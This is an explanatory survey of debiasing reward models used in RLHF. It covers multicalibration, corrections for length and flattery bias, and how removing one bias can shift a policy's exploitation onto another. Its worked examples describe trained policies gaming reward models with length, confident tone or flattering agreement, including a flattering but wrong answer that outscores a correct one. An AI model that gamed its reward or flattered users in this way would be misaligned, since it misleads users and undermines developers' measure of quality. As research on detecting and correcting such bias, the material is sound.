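# Can reward models be debiased against many spurious features at once?

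## Reward models, spurious features and what "debiased" can mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that score well. The score only approximates the quality that the developers want, called the true reward. Reward models often also give higher scores for length, flattery or a confident tone, and training pushes the language model towards whatever raises the score. Debiasing means removing the effect of such features on the score. Researchers have mostly attempted this one feature at a time, usually length, and they use "debiased" to describe several different results.

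### How a reward model learns, and how developers use it

The training data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the one that a human labeller preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual treatment. It assumes that a hidden reward function $r^*$ generates the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the strengths of two competitors into the probability that one beats the other. Write $s_1=r^*(x,y_1)$ and $s_2=r^*(x,y_2)$ for the hidden scores of two answers to a prompt $x$. The probability that the labeller prefers the first answer is then

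$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1-s_2),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

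$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. Quality does not appear anywhere in this loss. Any property that helps to predict the labeller's choice lowers it, including properties that the developers would rather ignore.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+f(x)$ adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine this shift. A score of 4 for an answer about tax law and 2 for an answer about soup therefore doesn't show that the tax answer is better. This matters for debiasing because many tests pool answers to different prompts. If the prompts that attract long answers happen to have high shifts, length and score will correlate in the pool even where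 length makes no difference between two answers to the same prompt.

Developers use the finished score in two ways. In best-of-N, they draw N answers from the reference policy, which is the language model before optimisation, and keep the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, and only the order of the scores within one prompt matters. As N grows, best-of-N increasingly selects answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

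The alternative is to train the language model, now called the policy $\pi$, to raise its average score while paying a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

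$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta=0.5$, one undeserved point for length makes an answer $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times as likely, relative to an equally good short one, as it was before. Real training only approximates this optimum.

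Rafailov and colleagues prove that shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does no harm here either, because the shift cancels in $Z(x)$. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore agree on the ranking of every pair and still produce different policies. A correction that shrinks or stretches the scores changes how hard the policy optimises, whether or not it removes the intended bias.

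### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a property of an answer that predicts the preference label in the data but is not part of true quality. Work on image and text classifiers uses a near-synonym, "shortcut", which *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) defines as a feature that predicts the label in training but not when conditions change in deployment. Someone has to decide which properties are part of quality. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter, which the analyst must judge case by case.

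Lamparth and colleagues give a formal version. Take a list of measurable features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and a fixed test set of prompts and answers, the audit distribution. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if the expected true reward

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid x,\,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big]$$

stays the same when one also learns the value of $\phi_i$. In other words, once the prompt and the other features are known, $\phi_i$ carries no further news about quality. The verdict depends on the company a feature keeps. If the list includes a good measure of how much relevant information an answer contains, length may come out as spurious. Without that measure, length stands in for information and counts as relevant.

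Length is the standard hard case. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted score against length for 4,000 answers and found that longer ones tended to score higher. They took this as a departure from human intent, since length alone should not determine helpfulness, but the longer answers may also have been better. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from quality, using an early version of GPT-4 as the judge rather than a reward model. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but no more informative, won less than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers, as did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. Answers that covered more relevant material won more often than ordinary ones, and brief answers won less often. For that judge, then, longer answers did better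 mostly because they contained more information.

Even the information route is open to dispute, since a reader with a simple question may not want every relevant aspect covered. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic customer who may write a longer and more detailed product review, which other customers find more helpful. Enthusiasm contributes to helpfulness here through the detail it produces, even though it looks like a feature to ignore. Removing every trace of it from the score would also remove some real quality.

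One option is to define debiasing more narrowly than making scores ignore length everywhere, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do in *One Bias After Another*. They found length biases in all five recent reward models they tested, some of them against long answers. For school mathematics problems, they generated a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a verbose correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. This standard works because correctness in mathematics is separate from wording. It is much less clear what to hold fixed for advice or an essay, where extra words may be part of what makes the answer good.

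### Four meanings of "debiased"

The weakest claim is that the reward model's score $R$ no longer correlates with the feature on test data. This can be checked by labelling each answer as having the feature ($W=1$) or lacking it ($W=0$) and comparing the average scores, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid W=0]$. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that this difference can also reflect other features that correlate with $W$. If the negative reviews in a test set contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise negativity, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores. Pooling answers across prompts also distorts the result. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. But among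 answers to the same prompt, the correlations for the four strongest models were negative after the correction, and three were larger in magnitude than before.

"Debiased" can also mean that the predictions are right on average in every group of examples that share a feature value. Suppose that labellers chose the longer answer in 64% of the pairs where the first answer is longer. A reward model whose predicted probabilities also average 64% on those pairs is accurate for that group, while a model that ignores length and averages 50% is off by 14 points. Multiaccuracy means that the average error is near zero in every group of a chosen class. Multicalibration also requires this within each group among examples with the same predicted value. Both conditions measure error against the labels, so if the labellers overrate long answers, a model can satisfy either condition and still reproduce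 their mistake.

A reward model is invariant to a feature if its score does not change when only that feature changes. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a feature $Z$ if $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$ and all else unchanged. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to reward models and uses "debiased" only for models that meet it. Checking invariance requires pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, and such pairs are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues note that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into its exact counterpart of length 50.

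Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. If the rewriter always fixes typos, both versions have their typos fixed, and the side effect cancels. This works when the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the attribute. The method estimates an average effect, which can be zero even if changing the attribute raises some answers' scores and lowers others'. A zero average effect is therefore a weaker condition than invariance.

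A score can be uncorrelated with a feature without being invariant to it, and the reverse is also possible. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that statistical independence between a prediction and a feature puts no bound on how often the prediction would change if the feature did. For example, a reward model could add a point for length on cooking questions and subtract one on legal questions. With equal numbers of each, and everything else balanced, the correlation between length and score would be zero, although lengthening any answer would change its score. Wang and colleagues train for independence and acknowledge that it is only a necessary condition for the invariance they want. For the reverse case, *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of reviews in which pizza tends to attract praise and sushi complaints. The food then predicts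 the sentiment, though swapping one dish for the other would not change what the reviewer felt.

Strict invariance may also be too strong a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that when all the variables are discrete, for almost every causal model, a function is invariant to a feature only if it uses no inputs that the feature influences. If the feature influences every input, only a constant score is invariant. Length influences nearly everything in an answer, so a reward model that is perfectly invariant to it might have little left to base its score on.

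For a developer, the most important claim is that the correction does no harm after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues test whether average true reward rises or falls between the policy $\pi$ optimised with the original reward and the policy $\pi'$ optimised with the corrected one. The relevant answers are the ones the optimised policy produces (the policy-induced distribution), which can differ a good deal from the audit distribution. Nobody can observe true reward directly, so experiments have to use stand-ins such as factual accuracy.

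A small example distinguishes the four claims. A user thinks that 91 is prime and asks for confirmation. One answer is short and correctly says that 91 is not prime, because it is 7 times 13. The other is several paragraphs long, praises the user's instinct for numbers, notes that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and agrees that it is prime. A hypothetical reward model gives 1 point for being correct, 0.8 for being long and 0.6 for flattering agreement, or 1.2 if the agreement is effusive. In its test set, long and short answers are equally often correct, but 75% of the long ones flatter in the ordinary way, compared with 25% of the short ones. One correction removes the 0.8 points for length. Long answers still score 0.3 points higher on average because they flatter more, so another correction removes those 0.3 points as well. The table adds two more answers to the original pair.

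| Answer | Original score | Length bonus removed | Length correlation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long, flattering, wrong | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correct, padded to several paragraphs | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Short, effusive, wrong | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The original model scores the long wrong answer above the short correct one. If the labellers also preferred the long wrong answer, the model may be accurate on the group of pairs with a longer first answer, and both corrections then make it less accurate there. Removing the bonus makes the score invariant to length, since padding no longer changes it, but the score still correlates with length. Removing that correlation breaks the invariance, because padding a correct answer then lowers its score by 0.3 points.

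Both corrections fix the ranking of the original pair. But when best-of-4 chooses among all four answers, it selects the padded correct answer under the original score and the effusive wrong one under either corrected score.

### The question and three views of it

Flattery caused the problem in that example because the corrections dealt only with length. The natural response is to correct for flattery too, then for confidence, formatting and any other spurious features that developers find. The question is whether developers can remove a reward model's reliance on many spurious features at once, or whether a policy trained on the corrected reward will exploit the features that remain.

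Multicalibration theory, which grew out of research on fair prediction, suggests that reward models can be debiased against many spurious features at once, because its procedures correct average errors across a very large class of groups simultaneously. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can shift optimisation onto other spurious features with no gain in true reward, which they call reward bias substitution. Alavi, who studies shortcuts in classifiers, proves for a simplified linear model that covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups. In this model, the outcome depends on how strong the uncovered shortcuts are compared with the real signal.

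## The case that many biases can be corrected together

Multicalibration began as a fairness condition for predictions about people. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a lender that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying a loan. The lender's model might give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability. That estimate could be correct on average for the community, but members who would have repaid would still lose out. To address this, the researchers propose requiring accurate predictions in every subgroup that a chosen family of simple tests can identify, however much the subgroups overlap.

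For a reward model, the groups are sets of comparisons. If the model overrates long answers, its predictions are too high on average when the first answer is longer. If it overrates flattery, they are too high on average when the first answer is more flattering. Each additional bias or combination of biases adds another group. The optimistic view depends on a procedure that corrects all of these averages and a proof that the procedure finishes.

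### Two conditions on the average error

Write $z$ for a comparison, consisting of a prompt and two answers. Let $c(z)$ be 1 if the labeller preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let $f(z)$ be the predicted probability that $c(z)=1$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call $f$ accurate in expectation on a group $G$, up to a tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)-c(z)\mid z\in G]\,\big|\le \alpha .$$

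They write this with the underlying probability of each outcome in place of the observed label, but over a large sample the two averages agree. Multiaccuracy asks for the same thing in every group of a class at once. The name comes from Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, who use a slightly different formula. They take a class $\mathcal{C}$ of functions with values between −1 and 1, and require

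$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(z)\,(f(z)-c(z))\big]\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal{C}.$$

To cover a group, the class includes the function that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and the negative of that function. This version doesn't divide by the size of the group, so it protects small groups less. For example, a group with 1% of the comparisons and an average error of 50 percentage points contributes only 0.005, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. The conditional version would reject the same group, because after dividing by group size the error is 0.5.

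Averages can hide a good deal even within one group. Suppose that labellers split evenly on every comparison in a group, and the model predicts 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest. The average prediction is 50%, as it should be, but the model has invented a distinction that the labels don't contain. Multicalibration rules this out. For every group $G$ in the class and every predicted value $v$, it requires

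$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(z)\mid z\in G,\ f(z)=v]-v\,\big|\le\alpha ,$$

with an allowance for a fraction $\alpha$ of each group to fail. Among the comparisons in the group that receive a prediction of 90%, labellers must have preferred the first answer about 90% of the time. For a reward model this is a useful addition, because exaggerated probabilities mean exaggerated score gaps and so harder optimisation.

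### Why the corrections come to an end

In each round of the procedure, an auditor, which can be a plain search through a list or a small learning algorithm, looks for a group whose average error exceeds $\alpha$. If it finds one, the procedure shifts every prediction in that group by the same amount to bring the group's average error to zero, and the auditor searches again. Because groups overlap, correcting one can increase the error in another, so it isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops. Corrections for length and flattery, for example, might keep undoing each other.

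The proof that this can't happen tracks the squared error $\mathbb{E}[(c-f)^2]$. Take the unconditional version of the definition, and let $e=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf 1_G(z)\,(c(z)-f(z))]$ be the error that the auditor has found on $G$, with $|e|>\alpha$. Adding $\delta$ to every prediction in $G$ lowers the squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(c-f-\delta\mathbf 1_G)^2]=2\delta e-\delta^2P(G).$$

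The best shift is $\delta=e/P(G)$, which also brings the group's average error to zero. It reduces the squared error by $e^2/P(G)$. Since $P(G)$ is at most 1, every round lowers the squared error by more than $\alpha^2$. If a shift pushes some predictions above 1 or below 0, moving them back to 1 or 0 can only reduce the error further, because the labels are all 0 or 1.

The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the loop stops after at most $1/\alpha^2$ rounds. With a tolerance of 0.05, that is at most 400 rounds, regardless of how many groups the class contains. The loop can't cycle either, because each round lowers the squared error. If correcting for flattery brings back an error on length, fixing it takes another round, but that round counts toward the same limit.

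When the error is measured within each group, the bound on the number of rounds depends on the share $\gamma$ of the data in the smallest group. Each round gains at least $\alpha^2\gamma$, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtain a bound of order $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$. For multicalibration, they divide the range of predictions into bands about $\alpha$ wide and shift only the part of a group that falls in one band, which raises the bound to order $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$. The number of groups doesn't affect either bound or the size of the corrected model, which consists of the original model plus one simple adjustment per round.

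Finding the next group to correct is harder. If the class of groups has no structure to exploit, the auditor has to check each group in turn, so the running time grows with the size of the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a general shortcut would also solve weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance when the class may not contain a perfect rule. Computer scientists believe this task is hard in the worst case. In practice, developers can use regressions or small decision trees as auditors, though these may miss some groups. The amount of labelled data needed also grows with the class, but slowly for a finite list of groups.

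Much of this view's appeal lies in its claim that correcting biases doesn't require giving up accuracy. Many fairness conditions lower accuracy, but every shift in this loop raises it, as measured by squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that any existing predictor can be made multicalibrated while adding less than $6\alpha$ to its squared error. That guarantee is useful only when the tolerance $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha=0.05$ it allows an increase of 0.30, while a model that always answers 50% has a squared error of just 0.25. Their more reassuring result is that if the procedure changes the predictions a lot, it improves them.

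### The loop on two features

Suppose labellers compare each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Long flattering answers and short plain ones each make up 40% of the data, while long plain answers and short flattering ones make up 10% each. Labellers prefer the answer to its reference 55% of the time in all four groups, so neither length nor flattery affects the labels. Suppose a reward model nevertheless predicts a preference rate of 75% for long flattering answers, 60% for long plain ones, 55% for short flattering ones and 40% for short plain ones. It adds 20 percentage points for length and 15 for flattery.

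The auditor checks four overlapping groups of answers: long, short, flattering and plain. The average error is $(0.4\times 20+0.1\times 5)/0.5=17$ points for long answers, 16 for flattering answers, −12 for short answers and −11 for plain ones. Long answers have the largest error, so the procedure lowers every prediction for a long answer by 17 points. It then repeats the search, each time correcting the group with the largest error. The table gives the error in each cell, in percentage points above or below the label rate.

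| After | Long, flattering | Long, plain | Short, flattering | Short, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +20 | +5 | 0 | −15 |
| Long lowered by 17 | +3 | −12 | 0 | −15 |
| Plain raised by 14.4 | +3 | +2.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Long lowered by 2.9 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Plain raised by 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.0 |

At first, the length correction makes the error on long plain answers worse. The model had overrated them by 5 points and now underrates them by 12, because the correction was based on the average error across long answers, most of which came from the flattering ones. Flattering answers still get 15 points more than plain answers of the same length. A developer who stopped here would have a model with no average error on long answers but with its whole flattery bonus, which a policy could exploit. An optimist would keep correcting, because the next correction removes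 most of the flattery bonus and most of the damage to long plain answers. After four corrections, no cell is off by more than about a tenth of a point.

All four cells approach zero here because the errors have a simple form. Let $L$ be 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and let $F$ do the same for flattery. The error at every stage has the form $e=a+bL+dF$, since each shift depends on one feature only. Once the average error is zero in all four groups, $\mathbb{E}[e]$, $\mathbb{E}[eL]$ and $\mathbb{E}[eF]$ are all zero, and so

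$$\mathbb{E}[e^2]=a\,\mathbb{E}[e]+b\,\mathbb{E}[eL]+d\,\mathbb{E}[eF]=0 .$$

The error must then be zero in every cell. The same argument holds for any number of features, as long as each adds its own separate amount to the error.

### When features interact

The result changes if the effect of one feature depends on another. With the same four cells, labellers might like an answer to be long or flattering but find the combination excessive. In this example, they prefer long flattering answers to the reference 50% of the time, long plain ones 75%, short flattering ones 75% and short plain ones 50%. The reward model predicts 55% for everything. The label rate among long answers is $(0.4\times 50+0.1\times 75)/0.5=55\%$, and it is also 55% among short, flattering and plain answers. The auditor therefore finds nothing to correct, and the loop stops while the model is wrong by 20 points on a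 fifth of the data.

Multicalibration on the same four groups doesn't help, because all the predictions are equal and there are no separate bands to check. It would have helped if the same errors had come from predictions that varied. For example, if the label rate were 55% everywhere and the predictions were 60%, 35%, 35% and 60%, checking long answers at each predicted value would have separated the flattering ones from the plain ones. The reliable fix is to add the combinations themselves as groups. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. The bound on rounds still holds with that many groups, but some of them will contain very few examples.

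Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove that the loop converges to the predictor closest to the best possible one, among those reachable by adding up the auditor's corrections. Their result allows several measures of closeness, including squared error. If the auditor proposes only separate shifts for length and flattery, the loop can reach only sums of the two, so it cannot capture an effect that appears only when both are present. An auditor that fits small decision trees can propose corrections for such combinations itself.

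Errors that cancel in this way also occur in real systems. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, were correct. After they multicalibrated the predictions across topics, computer-security answers with a predicted reliability of 70–80% had an average prediction of 76.1% and an actual accuracy of 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had compared several plausible options, and 90.6% for the rest, although the average prediction was about 76% in both groups.

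Fedorova and colleagues then added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model assigned the answers to these groups. On four question-answering benchmarks, the additional groups cut squared error by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with topics alone. Groups based only on reasoning also made predictions more accurate within topics, although the procedure was not given the topics. One correction can therefore reduce errors in several groups if those errors share a cause. But Fedorova and colleagues also prove that new groups can lower the final error only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss, or larger errors at some step of the procedure, and they give an example in which such groups still don't lower it. They used the predictions only to estimate reliability, not as a reward.

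No finite procedure covers every conceivable group. The examples that an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group, so only a perfect predictor could be accurate on every group. Correcting "many biases at once" therefore always means correcting the biases that some chosen auditor can express.

### Early experiments with faces

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that labeled photographs of faces as male or female. They trained it on a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. It was 98.4% accurate on further photographs from that collection, but on a different collection it misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. The auditor was a linear regression fitted to predict the classifier's errors from a compressed encoding of each image, without race or gender as an input.

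The loop stopped after seven rounds. The error rate fell to 11.3% for women, and from 20.4% to 8.2% for Black women. On a smaller collection, balanced by sex and skin colour, the auditor learned from 855 images and the loop took five rounds. The error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. The loop identified the groups with the worst errors from patterns in the errors, and it took far fewer rounds than the theoretical limit.

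Men's error rate on the first test collection, however, rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, even as the overall rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. Squared error averaged over everyone can also fall while one group's error rises. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee for any group that the auditor checks, but it only limits the new error rate to three times the old one plus a margin, which allows a rise of this size.

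The loop also wasn't clearly better than ordinary retraining. When Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the network on the same audit images, the overall error rate fell to 3.8% on the first collection and 2.2% on the balanced one, against 4.1% and 3.9% for the loop. The loop did better when audit images were scarce, and it works without access to the model's internals. The experiment also had labels that everyone could accept as correct, which developers can't assume for human preferences.

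### Three biases of a language-model judge

The closest application to reward models comes from *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026). It concerns language models that developers prompt to compare two answers in place of human evaluators. These judges often favour the answer in a particular position, the longer answer, or the answer from a model of their own family. The proposed method, CaLLM, treats all three biases as one multicalibration problem.

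The judge states its confidence that the first answer is better. CaLLM defines the judge's bias on a group of comparisons as the largest average gap, over a set of confidence bands, between this confidence and the human preference rate. For length, it groups comparisons by whether the first answer is shorter than the second, equally long or longer. For family, it groups them by which of the two answers, if any, comes from the judge's own model family. Every comparison has a first and a second answer, so for position the paper puts the two source models in alphabetical order and groups comparisons by whether the judge saw the alphabetically earlier model's answer first or second.

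In the main experiment, CaLLM received the judge's confidence and a compressed numerical representation of the difference between the two answers, rather than these groups. A method based on decision trees then searched these inputs for systematic errors against human labels. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the five datasets ranged from 709 comparisons to about 74,000. The paper compared CaLLM with the judge's raw confidence and with four published corrections. Three deal with position, for instance by running the judge twice with the answers swapped and averaging the results, and the fourth removes the estimated effect of length.

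| Bias | Median reduction with CaLLM | Best median reduction among the other corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Position | about 64% | about 36% |
| Length | about 60% | about 22% |
| Model family | about 46% | about 31% |

The reductions are relative to the raw judge. There were 14 combinations of dataset and bias, because one dataset doesn't record which models wrote the answers. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of them, and the three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets. On the largest dataset, CaLLM's remaining length error was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best alternative.

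Part of this advantage comes from learning from human labels, which some of CaLLM's competitors don't use. The paper therefore also tested ordinary calibration methods that had the same labels but made a single correction for all comparisons. CaLLM did better in all 14 combinations, which suggests that correcting by group helped beyond what the labels alone contributed.

The judge also became more accurate. Its agreement with human preferences rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and its log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell by about 24%. Accuracy was the highest of all the methods on four datasets and tied for highest on the fifth. The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose that the correction reverses some of the judge's verdicts, and that the corrected confidence in the new verdicts is 70%. If that figure is accurate, the new verdicts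 are right 70% of the time and the old ones were right 30% of the time, which is a gain of 40 points on those comparisons. In general,

$$\text{accuracy gain}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2f^*(z)-1|\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{verdict reversed}\}\big]-\text{slack},$$

where $f^*$ is the corrected confidence and the slack shrinks to zero as the tolerance does. The result requires multicalibration on the groups that the judge's original verdicts define. Some of the measured gain may have little to do with the three biases, though. A set of decision trees that sees representations of both answers and learns from human choices has much the same inputs as a reward model, and it can pick up any information about quality that the judge missed.

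*A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* evaluates a judge on fixed answers and doesn't train a policy. Its definition of bias is purely statistical, so the correction doesn't show whether length itself influences the judge, and it inherits any bias in the human labels.

CaLLM is also harder to use as a reward than as a judge, because it corrects probabilities for pairs of answers, whereas optimisation needs one score for each answer. For example, a model might compare answers of 300, 220 and 140 words, giving each a 55% chance of beating the next shorter one and the longest a 60% chance of beating the shortest. A correction that takes 15 points from any answer more than 100 words longer than its rival would change only the last comparison, to 45%. The longest answer would then beat the middle one, the middle one would beat the shortest, and the shortest would beat the longest. No set of scores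 can reproduce this cycle. Developers would have to fit new scores to the corrected probabilities, losing some of the correction, or correct each answer's chance of beating a fixed reference, as in the four-cell example.

### When ordinary training has already done the work

The loop can only improve a model that has group errors, and many models have few. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and language data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. For simple neural networks on tabular data, they found no statistically significant improvement in the worst group's calibration error over ordinary training. A plausible reason is that ordinary training already minimises prediction error, so if shifting the predictions for some simple group would lower that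 error, a flexible model will often have learned that shift.

Larger models had more room for improvement. On image and language data, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, sometimes by half or more. That error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model for detecting cancer in tissue images, and from 0.06 to 0.043 for a small language model that rated the toxicity of online comments.

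But isotonic regression, a standard method that ignores groups, brought the toxicity model down to 0.032. It fits a single rising curve that corrects each raw prediction. Hansen and colleagues found that it often came close to the multicalibration algorithms and needed no tuning. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and needed held-out data. On one tabular dataset, the split that was best for the worst group lowered overall accuracy by about 2%.

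*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites these results in its case for better algorithms. It attributes part of the difficulty to existing methods' repeated rounding of predictions to a fixed set of values. Fedorova and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. On their four benchmarks, an ordinary correction without groups accounted for 65% to 86% of the total reduction in squared error, and the topic and reasoning groups accounted for the rest.

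For a reward model, though, isotonic regression is a poor substitute even where it greatly reduces calibration error. It fits a rising curve, which never reverses the order of two predictions. If it is applied to the scores, a long wrong answer that scored above a short correct one will still score at least as high, and best-of-N will make the same choice unless the curve creates ties.

Good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee small errors in every group. In a simulation by Ye and Li, random forests often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger average errors in some groups. They also found that running the loop for too long starts to fit noise and raises the overall error, so the stopping point matters in practice.

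These findings suggest that the loop helps most when a model's errors don't come from the labels at hand. This was true of CaLLM's judge, since nobody had trained it on the human preferences that served as the standard. A reward model's training, however, already minimises a prediction error on preference labels, the same kind that an auditor would use. If the model still favours long answers, the auditor may find no average error to correct, because the labellers favoured them too.

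## The case that removing one bias moves exploitation to another

Multicalibration corrects a model's errors on a fixed set of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy generates new answers, with more of whatever still raises the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues attribute reward bias substitution to this and compare it to image classifiers, in which removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

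### Subtracting a feature from the score

Many corrections estimate how much the score depends on a feature and then subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues define the dependence through a regression. Write $\Phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)$ for the listed features of an answer and $\tilde R$ for the reward model's score. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde R],$$

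with both averages taken over the audit distribution. These are the coefficients of the weighted sum of features that best fits the score. Each one gives the change in the fitted score per unit of a feature when the other listed features stay the same. In the earlier example about the number 91, a fit with a constant term gives length a coefficient of 0.8 points if flattery is also on the list. Without flattery on the list, length absorbs part of its effect and the coefficient becomes 1.1.

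The correction for feature $i$ subtracts its fitted contribution:

$$M_i(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i .$$

Subtracting $g_i\phi_i$ from the score makes the target's coefficient exactly zero on the audit distribution and leaves the others unchanged, because least-squares coefficients are linear in the values being fitted. Fitting $\phi_i$ itself with the listed features gives a coefficient of 1 on $\phi_i$ and 0 on the rest, so the subtraction lowers only the target's coefficient, by $g_i$. If developers then check the target on the same data, the correction is bound to pass.

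Linear reliance describes a pattern in one set of answers and can differ in another. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses a more causal definition, the average score difference between two answers to the same prompt that differ only in one attribute. Linear reliance also pools answers to different prompts, which can distort it, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring each score and feature relative to the average for its prompt.

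### Why the policy can still drift

To show what happens after the subtraction, Lamparth and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each answer has three numerical features, which one can think of as length, stated confidence and quality. Among the reference policy's answers they follow a normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation matrix $\Sigma$. True reward is quality alone. If the score is a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$, the optimised policy's answers have the same spread as before, but their average moves from 0 to

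$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi]=\Sigma c/\beta .$$

A feature can therefore move even if it has no weight in the score, as long as it correlates with a feature that does.

Suppose the reward model adds one point per standard deviation of each feature, and $\beta=1$. Longer answers hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers are also slightly better, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.25. Confidence and quality are unrelated. The table gives the average of each feature after optimisation, in standard deviations.

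| Score used | Length | Confidence | Quality (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.75 | +0.50 | +1.25 |
| Length subtracted | −0.25 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Length and confidence subtracted | +0.25 | 0.00 | +1.00 |

Subtracting length makes the policy's answers shorter, but it also doubles the rise in confidence and lowers quality. The weight on confidence is still one point, but it has a larger effect because the length bonus had favoured long, hedged answers, which kept confidence down. In general, removing a weight of $a$ on length shifts the average of feature $j$ by $-\Sigma_{1j}\,a/\beta$. The regression coefficients don't reflect this shift, because for a score of this form they don't depend on the correlations between features.

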